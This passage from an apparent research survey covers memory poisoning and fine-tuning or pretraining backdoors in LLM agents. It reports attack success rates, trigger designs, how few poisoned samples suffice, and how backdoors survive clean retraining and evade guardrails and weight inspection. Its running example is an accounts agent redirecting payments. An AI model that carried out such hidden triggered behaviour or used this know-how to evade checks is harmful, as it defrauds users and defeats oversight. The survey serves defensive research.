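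The next table gives the results for the single-domain series with GPT-5.6-Luna. The first figure in each cell is for a plain payload, and the second is for a payload that another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had revised over several rounds. GPT-5.6-Sol received a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs on a separate set of synthetic tasks.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Acted on, once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Series affected at least once |
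|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 23% → 47% | 21% → 44% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 23% → 30% | 8% → 9% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 24% → 64% | 15% → 46% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 14% → 29% | 8% → 21% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 24% → 32% | 20% → 30% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

In every row, the share of later tasks affected is the product of the two columns before it. For A-MEM with the plain payload, $0.898 \times 0.234 = 0.210$. This suggests that the agent did what the attacker wanted only in sessions where it had retrieved the poison. The results are therefore unlikely to include ordinary mistakes, which made some of AgentPoison's figures hard to interpret.

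Storage was nearly certain in four of the five systems, so counting stored poison alone would have made those four look equally vulnerable. Even after retrieving the plain payload, the agent acted on it less than a quarter of the time. Rewriting the payload helped the attack mostly at this last step. With Letta, it raised the rate at which the agent acted on retrieved poison from 24% to 64%.

The systems can rank differently in the last two columns. With the plain payload, A-MEM and Letta had fairly similar shares of affected tasks, at 21% and 15%, but A-MEM's were spread over 46% of the series and Letta's over only 17%. With Letta, the poison seldom affected a series, but when it did, it affected most of the tasks that followed.

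An attack can also have little effect at first and more later. With the optimised payload, the Graphiti agent did what the attacker wanted during the poisoned session only 4% of the time, but did so later in 30% of the series.

The researchers reused the optimised payloads on three other models without adapting them. Graphiti had the lowest share of affected tasks on all four models, but the other results varied considerably. GLM-5.3-Flash with Letta retrieved the poison in every later session and acted on it in 15% of them. GPT-5.4-mini acted on it in 49% of later tasks with Memora and in 0.3% with Graphiti.

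### False facts sent by email

*MemoryDojo* plants instructions. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) also planted false facts, for example through an email saying that a colleague's email address has changed. The agent saves the new address and, when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, sends the message to the attacker. The accounts agent's case is the same attack with a bank account in place of the email address.

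Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models, after each agent had built up a memory from a simulated working week. The agents stored about 98% of the poison, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. That is far above *MemoryDojo*'s rates for plain payloads, but *MemoryDojo* counts every later task, relevant or not, whereas Torres and colleagues made one later request per attack, chosen to match the planted text. Their attacker also prepared for retrieval by sorting a public collection of company emails by topic, finding the topic nearest to the request he expected, and rewording his message until its embedding was close enough to that topic.

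ExpeL, which stores past action plans instead of facts, was the most resistant design, with rates of 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think it treats memories as examples and gives them less authority. But ExpeL also obeyed a standard prompt injection on first reading more often than any other design, 92% of the time, so resistance to one of these attacks is a poor predictor of resistance to the other.

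### Persistence and propagation

*MemoryDojo* distinguishes two ways poison can turn up in a later session. Persistence means the agent retrieves an entry from the original poisoned session. Propagation means it retrieves one that was created or rewritten after that session. In the accounts agent's case, the note from session 1 persists, while the payment record and the procedure are propagated copies.

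To avoid overstating how much poison spreads, the benchmark excludes retrieved memories from the record sent to the memory system when a session ends. This way, poison can't spread just because the agent saved its own context again. It spreads when the agent's actions or answers reflect it. A system that saves everything in the context would presumably produce more copies.

With plain payloads, later copies appeared in 18% (Graphiti) to 40% (A-MEM) of the sessions in which the agent retrieved any poison. With optimised payloads, the range was 37% to 63%. The original usually turned up alongside the copies, and sessions with copies alone made up at most 18% of the total. The researchers suggest that repeating a message across several entries may make it look like an established rule. Their data fit this but don't prove it, because a payload that persuades the agent more often will also leave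 more copies.

If an operator deleted only the original entries, the agent could still retrieve poisoned copies in all the sessions where they had appeared.

### Why memory systems differ

The differences between the five systems come largely from what each one stores and what it hands back.

- A-MEM keeps a note of each session, with much of its text, and links it to related notes. The poison stays close to its original wording and is easy to find.
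- Memora extracts short facts but keeps links to the full sessions they came from. A search can hit a harmless fact and bring the poisoned session along with it.
- Graphiti stores whole sessions too, but its search returns only facts about how people and things are related. In one banking series, the stored session contained the poison word for word and the facts that came back didn't mention it.
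- Mem0 has a language model extract facts from each session, and this step lost the plain payload about 40% of the time.
- Letta has a small core memory that goes into every context, in addition to what it searches for. Poison that reaches the core doesn't have to match the user's request.

Letta's core also explains why the effect did not fade over time in that system. In the mixed-domain series, the share of affected tasks fell in the other four systems as more sessions followed the poisoned one, but with Letta it stayed at around 15% more than 30 sessions later.

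These comparisons are between complete products, each with its own settings. Mem0 returned up to 20 items per search and A-MEM returned five, so the results don't isolate the effect of the storage format.

### A memory that is already full

In most of these series, the memory started empty and the poison arrived in the first session, which favours the attacker. When the researchers moved the optimised payload to the middle of the series, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46% to 7% with Letta and from 44% to 32% with A-MEM. With Mem0 it rose slightly, from 21% to 25%.

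The 31 series with earlier conversations are a harder test. After about 50 benign sessions, the poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, compared with up to 14.3% in the same mixed tasks without the history. The paper doesn't state whether these payloads were plain or optimised. The agents stored the poison as often as before but retrieved it less, because there were more other memories to retrieve. With Letta the effect disappeared, perhaps because older material had already filled the core memory.

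Memora's rate of 5.3% is less reassuring over a long period. The mixed series average about 21 sessions after the poisoned one, so that rate works out to roughly one affected task per series. Memora had at least one affected task in 45% of the series, and a single one is enough to do harm if it is a payment.

The earlier conversations were also general chat from a different benchmark, and few would have been about the same tasks. Sunil and colleagues' results suggest that records on the same subject would compete more strongly, though they had only six such records.

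### Memory that several people share

MINJA works only if the attacker's records reach the memory store that serves the victim. Dong and colleagues say that many agent designs share memory among all users because it gives the agent more experience to draw on. Sunil and colleagues make the same case for hospital staff, whose questions overlap. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account.

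The other studies mostly leave out shared memory. Dash and colleagues exclude it explicitly, and Torres and colleagues give each agent a single user. None of these papers tests the same attack on shared and separate memories, so the size of sharing's effect is unknown. Sharing exposes more people to each poisoned record, but it also adds ordinary records that compete for retrieval, so it could help or hinder an attack.

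If the accounts agent keeps one memory for all the company's clerks, a note saved in one clerk's session can misdirect another clerk's payment. If suppliers can also ask the agent about their own invoices, and it saves those conversations in the same memory, every supplier has the same access as a MINJA attacker. Giving suppliers a separate memory would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop an attack through the price list, which the agent reads for a clerk and saves in the clerks' memory.

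## How does poisoned fine-tuning data give an agent a hidden behaviour?

A poisoned training example changes the model's parameters, unlike a planted document or a false memory. For example, the accounts company's 50 doctored cases could teach its agent to skip the bank-account check whenever an invoice has a certain reference code.

### What a poisoned case teaches

The table compares two cases from the company's training set. The invoices are identical except that the second one carries the attacker's code.

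| Step | Clean case | Poisoned case | Does training score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice | The same | No |
| Agent's action | Opens the invoice | The same | Yes |
| Tool result | The invoice | The same invoice, with the code | No |
| Agent's action | Looks up the supplier's account on file | Pays the account printed on the invoice | Yes |
| Tool result | The account on file | Confirmation of payment | No |
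| Agent's action | Pays the account on file | Tells the clerk that it has paid | Yes |
| Tool result | Confirmation of payment | – | No |
| Agent's action | Tells the clerk that it has paid | – | Yes |

Both cases end with the same message to the clerk. Anyone who checks only the final messages won't find the poisoned one.

The last column follows the usual convention for fine-tuning, in which training scores only what the agent itself wrote and treats everything else as context. *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored coding agents (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), describes this convention. The fine-tuning loss given earlier follows it too, since it has terms only for the agent's actions. The reference code is in a tool result, so the model doesn't learn to write the code, but it can learn to act on it. A model that fits both the 50 doctored cases and the other 4,950 has to use some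 difference between them, and the code is the most reliable one.

The code may not be the only feature the doctored cases share. If all 50 came from the same supplier, the model might learn to skip the check for that supplier whether or not the code appears. Syros and colleagues guarded against this by pairing each poisoned trajectory with a clean copy that lacked the trigger and continued normally. In both copies, they also turned off scoring for everything before the point where the trigger appeared or would have appeared, so these examples taught the model only what to do next.

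The aim is a model that behaves in two different ways. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define it in terms of a policy, which maps an observation $o$ to probabilities over actions. For a trigger $t$ and parameters $\theta'$ after the attack,

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o, \\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

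where $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious policy and $\pi^{\star}$ is the one that does the user's task. Real backdoors only approximate this. The attack success rate measures how often the first line holds, and the false-trigger rate measures how often the malicious action appears without the trigger.

### Where the trigger can be

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained agents to download malicious software when a command contained a trigger, to click a hidden button on a web page, and to buy a particular product whenever a shop listed it. They distinguished active attacks, in which the attacker types the trigger into the agent's input, from passive attacks, in which the agent encounters it in its environment.

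With half of the training data poisoned, at most 500 samples, these attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time on models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. None of the agents carried out the malicious action without the trigger. At lower poison rates, the result depended on the training method. At 20%, the operating-system attack on one model worked 35% of the time with one fine-tuning method and 100% with another.

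Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, also separated triggers in the user's query from triggers in an observation, and they distinguished backdoors by what they change. A backdoor can change the final result, as when a shopping agent picks one brand over better products. It can also change only the steps in between, as when an agent always uses a translation service the attacker chose but still returns a correct translation. Yang and colleagues point out that the trigger can be an ordinary phrase, such as a request for sneakers, so users set off the backdoor themselves and the attacker doesn't need any contact with the agent after training.

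The accounts agent's backdoor is passive because its trigger is the code on the invoice. It changes the result by sending the money to the wrong account. A backdoor that paid the right account but also sent the contract to a competitor would change only the intermediate steps, and the clerk would have even less reason to notice.

### Poisoned trajectories

*Malice in Agentland* covers three ways for an attacker to get a backdoor into an agent: supplying poisoned trajectories, releasing a model that already has a backdoor, and tampering with the environment where a developer collects trajectories. In most of the experiments, the malicious action was a tool call that sent private information to the attacker's server.

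Boisvert and colleagues used two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent calls tools to serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. They collected 4,000 successful retail trajectories from a larger model, then made poisoned ones by adding the trigger to a tool result and inserting the malicious call straight after it. In WebArena, the agent carries out tasks on websites. They started with 45,000 observation-action pairs, copied some of them, hid the trigger in the copied pages and replaced the actions with malicious ones.

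| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-bench | 80 | 2% | 1% |
| τ-bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Just above zero |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99% |

For WebArena, 225 samples was the smallest number that had any effect. The counts for the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because a τ-bench sample is a whole conversation and a WebArena sample is a single step.

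On τ-bench, 20 extra samples turned a backdoor that hardly ever worked into one that nearly always did. By that measure, the 50 doctored cases at the accounts company would probably be too few, and 100 might be enough. The exact threshold is less certain than the jump itself, because it could change with another training run, model or trigger. Separate research covers how many poisoned examples ordinary language models need.

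The attack was less reliable only on the smallest model. With 200 poisoned samples (5%), it worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The wording of the trigger mattered more than its length. In WebArena, a 100-token trigger made of ordinary prose about website accessibility worked 98% of the time at a 5% poison rate. A random-looking string of the same length worked 8% of the time at the same rate and 59% of the time at a 25% rate. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the model needs more examples to learn text without natural linguistic patterns.

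### Why good performance hides the backdoor

The poisoned agents performed their tasks better than the model they were fine-tuned from. The table gives success on τ-bench's retail tasks for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| Clean trajectories only | 41.7% |
| 5% poisoned | 35.4% |
| 25% poisoned | 36.5% |
| 50% poisoned | 39.1% |

Boisvert and colleagues write that the compromised models consistently match the clean ones. These figures show a gap of 3 to 6 points, but each has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is real. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data wouldn't see the gap anyway, because they have no clean version to compare with. They can only compare the new model with the original, and the new one completes far more tasks.

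This works because leaking data doesn't interfere with the task, so the agent makes one extra call and carries on with the customer's order. When the researchers trained a web agent to go to the attacker's website instead, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. An operator would quickly notice so many failures. The accounts agent's backdoor is harder to notice, like the leak, because every invoice appears as paid and nothing seems wrong until a supplier complains.

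The backdoor also worked on a different kind of task, but mainly in the larger agents. Agents with 7 billion parameters, poisoned on retail tasks at a 5% rate, leaked data in 82% of airline tasks when the trigger appeared. Under the same conditions, agents with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 1% of airline tasks, although the attack had worked on almost half of their retail tasks. Testing an agent only on the kind of task it was trained for can therefore overstate how widely a backdoor works.

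### A backdoored base model

Many developers download a model that someone else has already trained, so they never see the data that produced the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a developer could remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data. For τ-bench, they took a model trained at a 50% poison rate and fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples of airline tasks and general tool use. For WebArena, they took a model trained at a 25% poison rate and fine-tuned it on the original dataset without the poison.

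After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-bench and every time on WebArena. Task success rose at first, so the models were learning from the clean data. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that their agents' backdoors also still worked at least 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning.

Clean trajectories don't contain the trigger, so no term in their loss depends on what the model does when the trigger is present. Training on them adjusts $\pi^{\star}$, the model's policy without the trigger, and affects $\pi^{\dagger}$, its policy with the trigger, only as a side effect. That side effect can be stronger with more training or larger changes to the parameters.

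All of these backdoors were also trained on more poisoned data than they needed. A 50% poisoning rate gives a model about 20 times as much poisoned data as it took to reach 97%, so these tests don't establish how well a backdoor trained on just over the necessary amount would survive.

Boisvert and colleagues tested reinforcement learning at a lower rate, 5%. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The researchers gave a poisoned agent 200 clean retail tasks and rewarded it only for completing them.

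| Stage | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned agent | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one round | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two rounds | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three rounds | 45.3% | 99.6% |

They attribute this to the reward, which doesn't penalise a leak if the agent still finishes the task. That is a sound worry about rewarding outcomes, but the experiment doesn't test it, because none of the 200 tasks contained the trigger. The agent had no occasion to leak anything, so even a reward designed to penalise leaks would have had none to penalise.

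A developer can also inspect the model's parameters. *Watch the Weights*, a method from 2025, compares a fine-tuned model with its original, finds the main directions in which the parameters changed, and flags any input that activates those directions to an unusual degree. In these tests it flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks, which is too many false alarms to be useful. The method needs clean data to establish what is normal, and the researchers used data from somewhat different tasks. Better-matched data might reduce the false alarms, but someone who has just downloaded a model may not have any.

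### A poisoned environment

The attacker in the first two routes has to supply data or a model. In the third, they only control something an agent reads while a developer is collecting training data, such as a web page or a tool's output.

Developers often let a strong model, the teacher, attempt many tasks, and then train a cheaper model, the student, on its trajectories. An attack on this process has four steps:

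1. The attacker hides an instruction in a page or tool that the teacher is likely to use.
2. The teacher reads the instruction and obeys it, for instance by sending the user's details to an outside server.
3. The developer's program saves the trajectory, including both the instruction and the teacher's response to it.
4. The student trains on the trajectory and learns to respond in the same way.

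In the WebArena version, the poisoned data had to pass a quality filter. The pipeline sent agents with different personalities to explore websites, then used another model to write a goal that fit what each agent had done and a third to judge whether the trajectory made sense for that goal. Only highly rated trajectories went into the training set, yet 1,242 of its 54,000 samples (2.3%) were poisoned. In the τ-bench version, where the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to keep compliance records, 200 of 4,000 samples (5%) were poisoned.

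After training, the student models followed the instruction in 100% of τ-bench tasks and 92% of WebArena tasks. They also completed more of their assigned tasks, rising from 23% to 44% on τ-bench and from 0.6% to 16% on WebArena.

Prompt injection alone does not explain the attack's high success rate. Boisvert and colleagues checked this because their tests used the same text for the injected instruction and the trigger. Before fine-tuning, that text worked on the student models 17% of the time on τ-bench and 41% on WebArena. It nearly always worked after they were fine-tuned on the poisoned data.

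This answers part of the objection. The poisoning clearly left the students more vulnerable than before, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the paper gives no result for a student trained on clean trajectories. That student would also have become better at calling tools, and so perhaps at carrying out an injected command. The missing result matters most for WebArena, where the untrained student could hardly complete any task. The attacker also still has to show the agent an open instruction. *Malice in Agentland* separates the trigger from the instruction in its formal description of the attack but combines them in its tests. The evidence for a hidden trigger would be stronger if the teacher saw the instruction next to a harmless phrase and the student later reacted to the phrase alone.

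The accounts company's risk comes from collecting practice cases on the live purchasing portal. The stronger model might follow a supplier's hidden command only occasionally. But if enough of those failures end up in the training set, the cheaper replacement model could follow the command nearly every time, for as long as the company uses it.

### Screening the training set

A developer could screen the trajectories before training. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe text, on their poisoned datasets. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of poisoned samples the model caught, and the second is the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

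| Guardrail model | Poisoned trajectories, WebArena | Poisoned trajectories, τ-bench | Poisoned environment, WebArena | Poisoned environment, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

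The only guardrail that clearly succeeds is AprielGuard, and only on the poisoned web environment, where the samples contain an explicit instruction to the agent. The directly poisoned trajectories have no such instruction, only a harmless passage of text followed by a call to a tool the agent is allowed to use. To detect that the call is out of place, a guardrail has to compare it with the user's task.

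GPT-OSS-Safeguard has a high false-positive rate on τ-bench because customers in the benchmark give their addresses and card details, and the guardrail flags personal information wherever it appears. The scoring counted a catch only if the guardrail flagged the right turn in the conversation. A developer who discarded every conversation with any flag would therefore remove more of the poisoned data than the table suggests, but would also lose about half of the clean data.

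Even the best filtering result might not prevent an attack. AprielGuard removed 69% of the 1,242 poisoned web samples, which would leave about 380. Boisvert and colleagues consider this enough for an attack because it is more than 225, but they didn't train a model on the filtered data. The attack first had any effect at 225 samples and reached 99% at 454, and both thresholds come from a different trigger and a different model. For τ-bench, by their figures, 158 poisoned samples would remain after the strictest filter, more than the 100 that worked in the direct attack.

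Given the jump in the earlier table, a filter that removed a fifth of 100 poisoned τ-bench samples might reduce the attack's success rate from 97% to 1%. But an attacker who expected the filter could add a few dozen more samples to make up for it.

Guardrails that ran while the agents worked did little better. Attacks on the agents with 7 and 8 billion parameters still succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time when Granite Guardian or LlamaFirewall checked each observation and action.

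### Triggers made of ordinary words

Researchers have used themes, long templates and changes of language as triggers, as well as particular words. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend, in their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, thinking of triggers as conditional patterns rather than fixed strings.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used one to five words common in a particular field as the trigger for a backdoor. The backdoor activates when a question contains all of the words, in any order and any distance apart. The attacker chooses words that a certain group, such as people caring for a relative with dementia, will use naturally, and publishes the model as a specialist assistant for that group. The victims then include the trigger in their own questions, so nobody has to insert it.

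When the backdoor activates, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user, sends this information out in a tool call that resembles an ordinary search, and then answers the question. Each call is normal for such an agent, and the harm comes from putting the user's information from the first call into the second.

Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 samples for each combination of words. The agents leaked the data in response to 94% to 99% of triggered questions, more often with longer combinations. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell by less than 1%.

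False activations were rare, at about 1% of other questions for a single trigger word and at most 0.3% for two or more. But those questions came from a general-purpose dataset, and few would have been about the chosen field. A harder test would use questions that contain only some of the trigger words, or that come from the same group of users. Without such a test, it's unclear whether the models had learned the exact combination or just the subject. The difference would matter to someone trying to find the trigger, though it might not matter to an attacker.

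The attacker's server can also reply to the disguised search with relevant information, worded to lead the conversation towards details the attacker doesn't yet have. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns would reveal about 7.8 of 10 personal details if the user cooperated fully, and about 2.6 if each turn had only a 50% chance of continuing the conversation as the attacker intended. They calculated these figures by combining success rates from separate experiments, without measuring them in conversations with people, and they describe the first as an upper bound. They may also have miscalculated it, because their printed formula gives only 5 or 6 details with their own success rates.

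### Backdoors in coding agents

Unlike newer agents, the models in *Malice in Agentland* and most of those in the other studies don't write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Syros and colleagues attacked two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, running as coding agents. The trigger appeared in a file's name or contents, so the agent came across it while doing an ordinary task. The malicious actions were deleting the user's files, leaking the user's commands, and giving the attacker remote access. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the action took effect on the test machine.

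| Poison rate | Success on tasks like those in training | Success on unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

These poison rates are relative to the clean trajectories. Each poisoned trajectory came with its clean copy, so a rate of 50% means that a quarter of the training set was poisoned. False triggers occurred in only one of the twelve combinations of model, action and poison rate, where they averaged 5%.

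Syros and colleagues conclude that a reliable backdoor in a modern reasoning agent takes more than a few poisoned trajectories. This seems to contradict the τ-bench result, where a 2.5% poison rate was enough. Much of the difference may come from how much the test tasks differed from the training data. On familiar tasks, the coding agents' backdoors also worked well at the lower rate, and the smaller τ-bench model's backdoor nearly disappeared when the model moved from retail to airline tasks. Neither study varied both the poison rate and the type of model under the same conditions, so it is still unknown how reasoning affects the amount of poison needed.

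The poisoned examples included reasoning in which the agent noted the trigger and decided to act on it. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger one. A backdoor that depends on such reasoning leaves evidence in the agent's reasoning. Syros and colleagues cite other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless, so this may not remain a dependable sign.

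The first stage of training made the agents worse at ordinary coding, so the attacker added a short stage of reinforcement learning on clean tasks to repair the damage. The table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks.

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4B, poisoned | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
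| 4B, repaired | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9B, poisoned | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B, repaired | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

After the repair, the smaller model scored higher than the original on one benchmark and close to it on the other. The larger model's scores improved only slightly. Syros and colleagues report that the repair recovered most of the loss, but for the larger model this is true only if one excludes tasks that timed out, which users would also notice. The backdoor survived almost unchanged in both models, as it had in the τ-bench experiment.

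After publishing the model, the attacker can't control which program runs it. The poisoned examples came from Claude Code. In one comparison, the leaking backdoor worked 97% of the time in Claude Code for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. It still worked 74% and 77% of the time in Pi, another coding program, and 37% and 63% in Codex, where commands take a different form.

An attacker can also deliberately restrict the backdoor to one program. In another experiment, the model was meant to act on the trigger only if a tool specific to Claude Code was listed as available. The attack then succeeded 63% of the time for the smaller model and 95% for the larger. With the tool removed, or in Pi, it never succeeded, even though the trigger was present. A company that tested a downloaded model without the tools it would have in real use could therefore give it the exact trigger and see nothing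 wrong.

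## Do findings about poisoned language models hold for agents?

Most research on poisoned training data uses models that only write text. It examines how much poisoned data an attacker needs and whether a backdoor survives later training, including training meant to remove it. A few experiments now address the same questions for agents.

### How much poison does an attacker need?

If the accounts company enlarges its training set from 5,000 cases to 50,000 and the number of poisoned cases stays at 100, the poison rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. This protects the company only if the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned cases and not on their number.

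For text models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter far more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, poisoned the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text taken mostly from the public web. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

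Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

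Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The curve they fitted to the results was

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact values are only a rough guide. A similar formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo puts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, but in the experiments themselves it took 50 to 90 to make that model switch to German.

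*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports numbers in the same range for an even simpler behaviour, answering a triggered request with the word "Sure". The rate of "Sure" responses rose to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50, and the trend was similar in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

These numbers can change with training settings. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the parameters, by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The training method may matter too. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make models work a chosen name, place or year into their stories and poems. The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time on average with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and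 4.7% with full fine-tuning. They think full fine-tuning dilutes the poison, but their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, which could explain some of the gap.

### What gibberish leaves out

If a backdoor is meant to make a model produce gibberish, any gibberish counts as success. Replying in German or complying with a harmful request takes more skill, but the model can already do both, so the poisoned examples only have to connect the behaviour to the trigger. A backdoored accounts agent must choose the payment tool, copy the right account number into the right field and then continue its work normally.

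Souly and colleagues leave backdoors in agents to future work, along with the question of whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Some evidence suggests that they do. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, models learned to say "Sure" more reliably than they learned to write the harmful content that was meant to follow. In *PoisonForge*, the attack's success rate fell from 33.7% to 11.4% as the requested output grew from 100 words to 1,000.

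Poisoning an agent through fine-tuning hasn't taken many more examples than poisoning a language model. In *Malice in Agentland*, 100 poisoned trajectories were enough for one benchmark and 454 poisoned steps for the other. That is one to nine times the 50 to 90 examples needed to poison GPT-3.5, although a trajectory contains much more text than a question and answer.

That comparison doesn't show whether the number of poisoned trajectories or their share of the dataset matters for agents. Boisvert and colleagues changed the amount of poison in datasets of roughly constant size, so the number and the share rose together. An experiment that separated them would keep the number of poisoned trajectories fixed and add clean ones. The closest experiments are on pretraining, and they also test whether a backdoor lasts until the model becomes an agent.

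### Does a backdoor survive later training?

After pretraining, developers usually post-train a model in several stages that teach it to follow instructions, avoid harmful answers and use tools. A backdoor planted in web text must survive all of these stages to affect the resulting agent.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) made this a prominent concern. The researchers fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, including one that made it insert vulnerabilities into code. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Because the researchers added the backdoors after pretraining, the experiment didn't show whether poisoned web text could have the same effect.

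Souly and colleagues' own backdoors were less durable. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, further training on about 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. The backdoor that made GPT-3.5 switch to German faded faster. After 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time.

Those 100 examples didn't contain the trigger, but they taught the model not to write German, which was the backdoored behaviour. Clean agent trajectories rarely correct a backdoored behaviour so directly, which may partly explain why the agent backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* survived clean fine-tuning.

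### From poisoned web text to an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) follows a backdoor from the first stage of training to the last. It assumes an attacker who can get documents into the pretraining data but knows nothing about the model, its later training or the program that will run it. The researchers trained three models from scratch on the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 short documents, was poison.

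They then turned the models into command-line agents, which write commands for a computer's terminal, in three stages that used only clean data:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of terminal commands, general instructions and safe answers.
2. Training on 9,369 pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, to reinforce safe behaviour.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks that a program could check.

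The attacker wanted the agent to write a command that downloads a script from his server and runs it. The model has to memorise only one fixed command, and the attacker can change the script whenever he likes.

One trigger was a rare string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which people who work there would type anyway. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that hadn't appeared in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the pattern rather than just memorizing specific paths.

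Hu and colleagues gave each agent about 1,000 requests and sampled 32 responses to each. In their headline figures, a request counts as a success if at least one of the 32 responses contained the attacker's command. The appendix also gives the success rate for a single attempt. The table shows both rates after the final stage, averaged over three training runs, for the more effective of their two kinds of poison.

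| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% |

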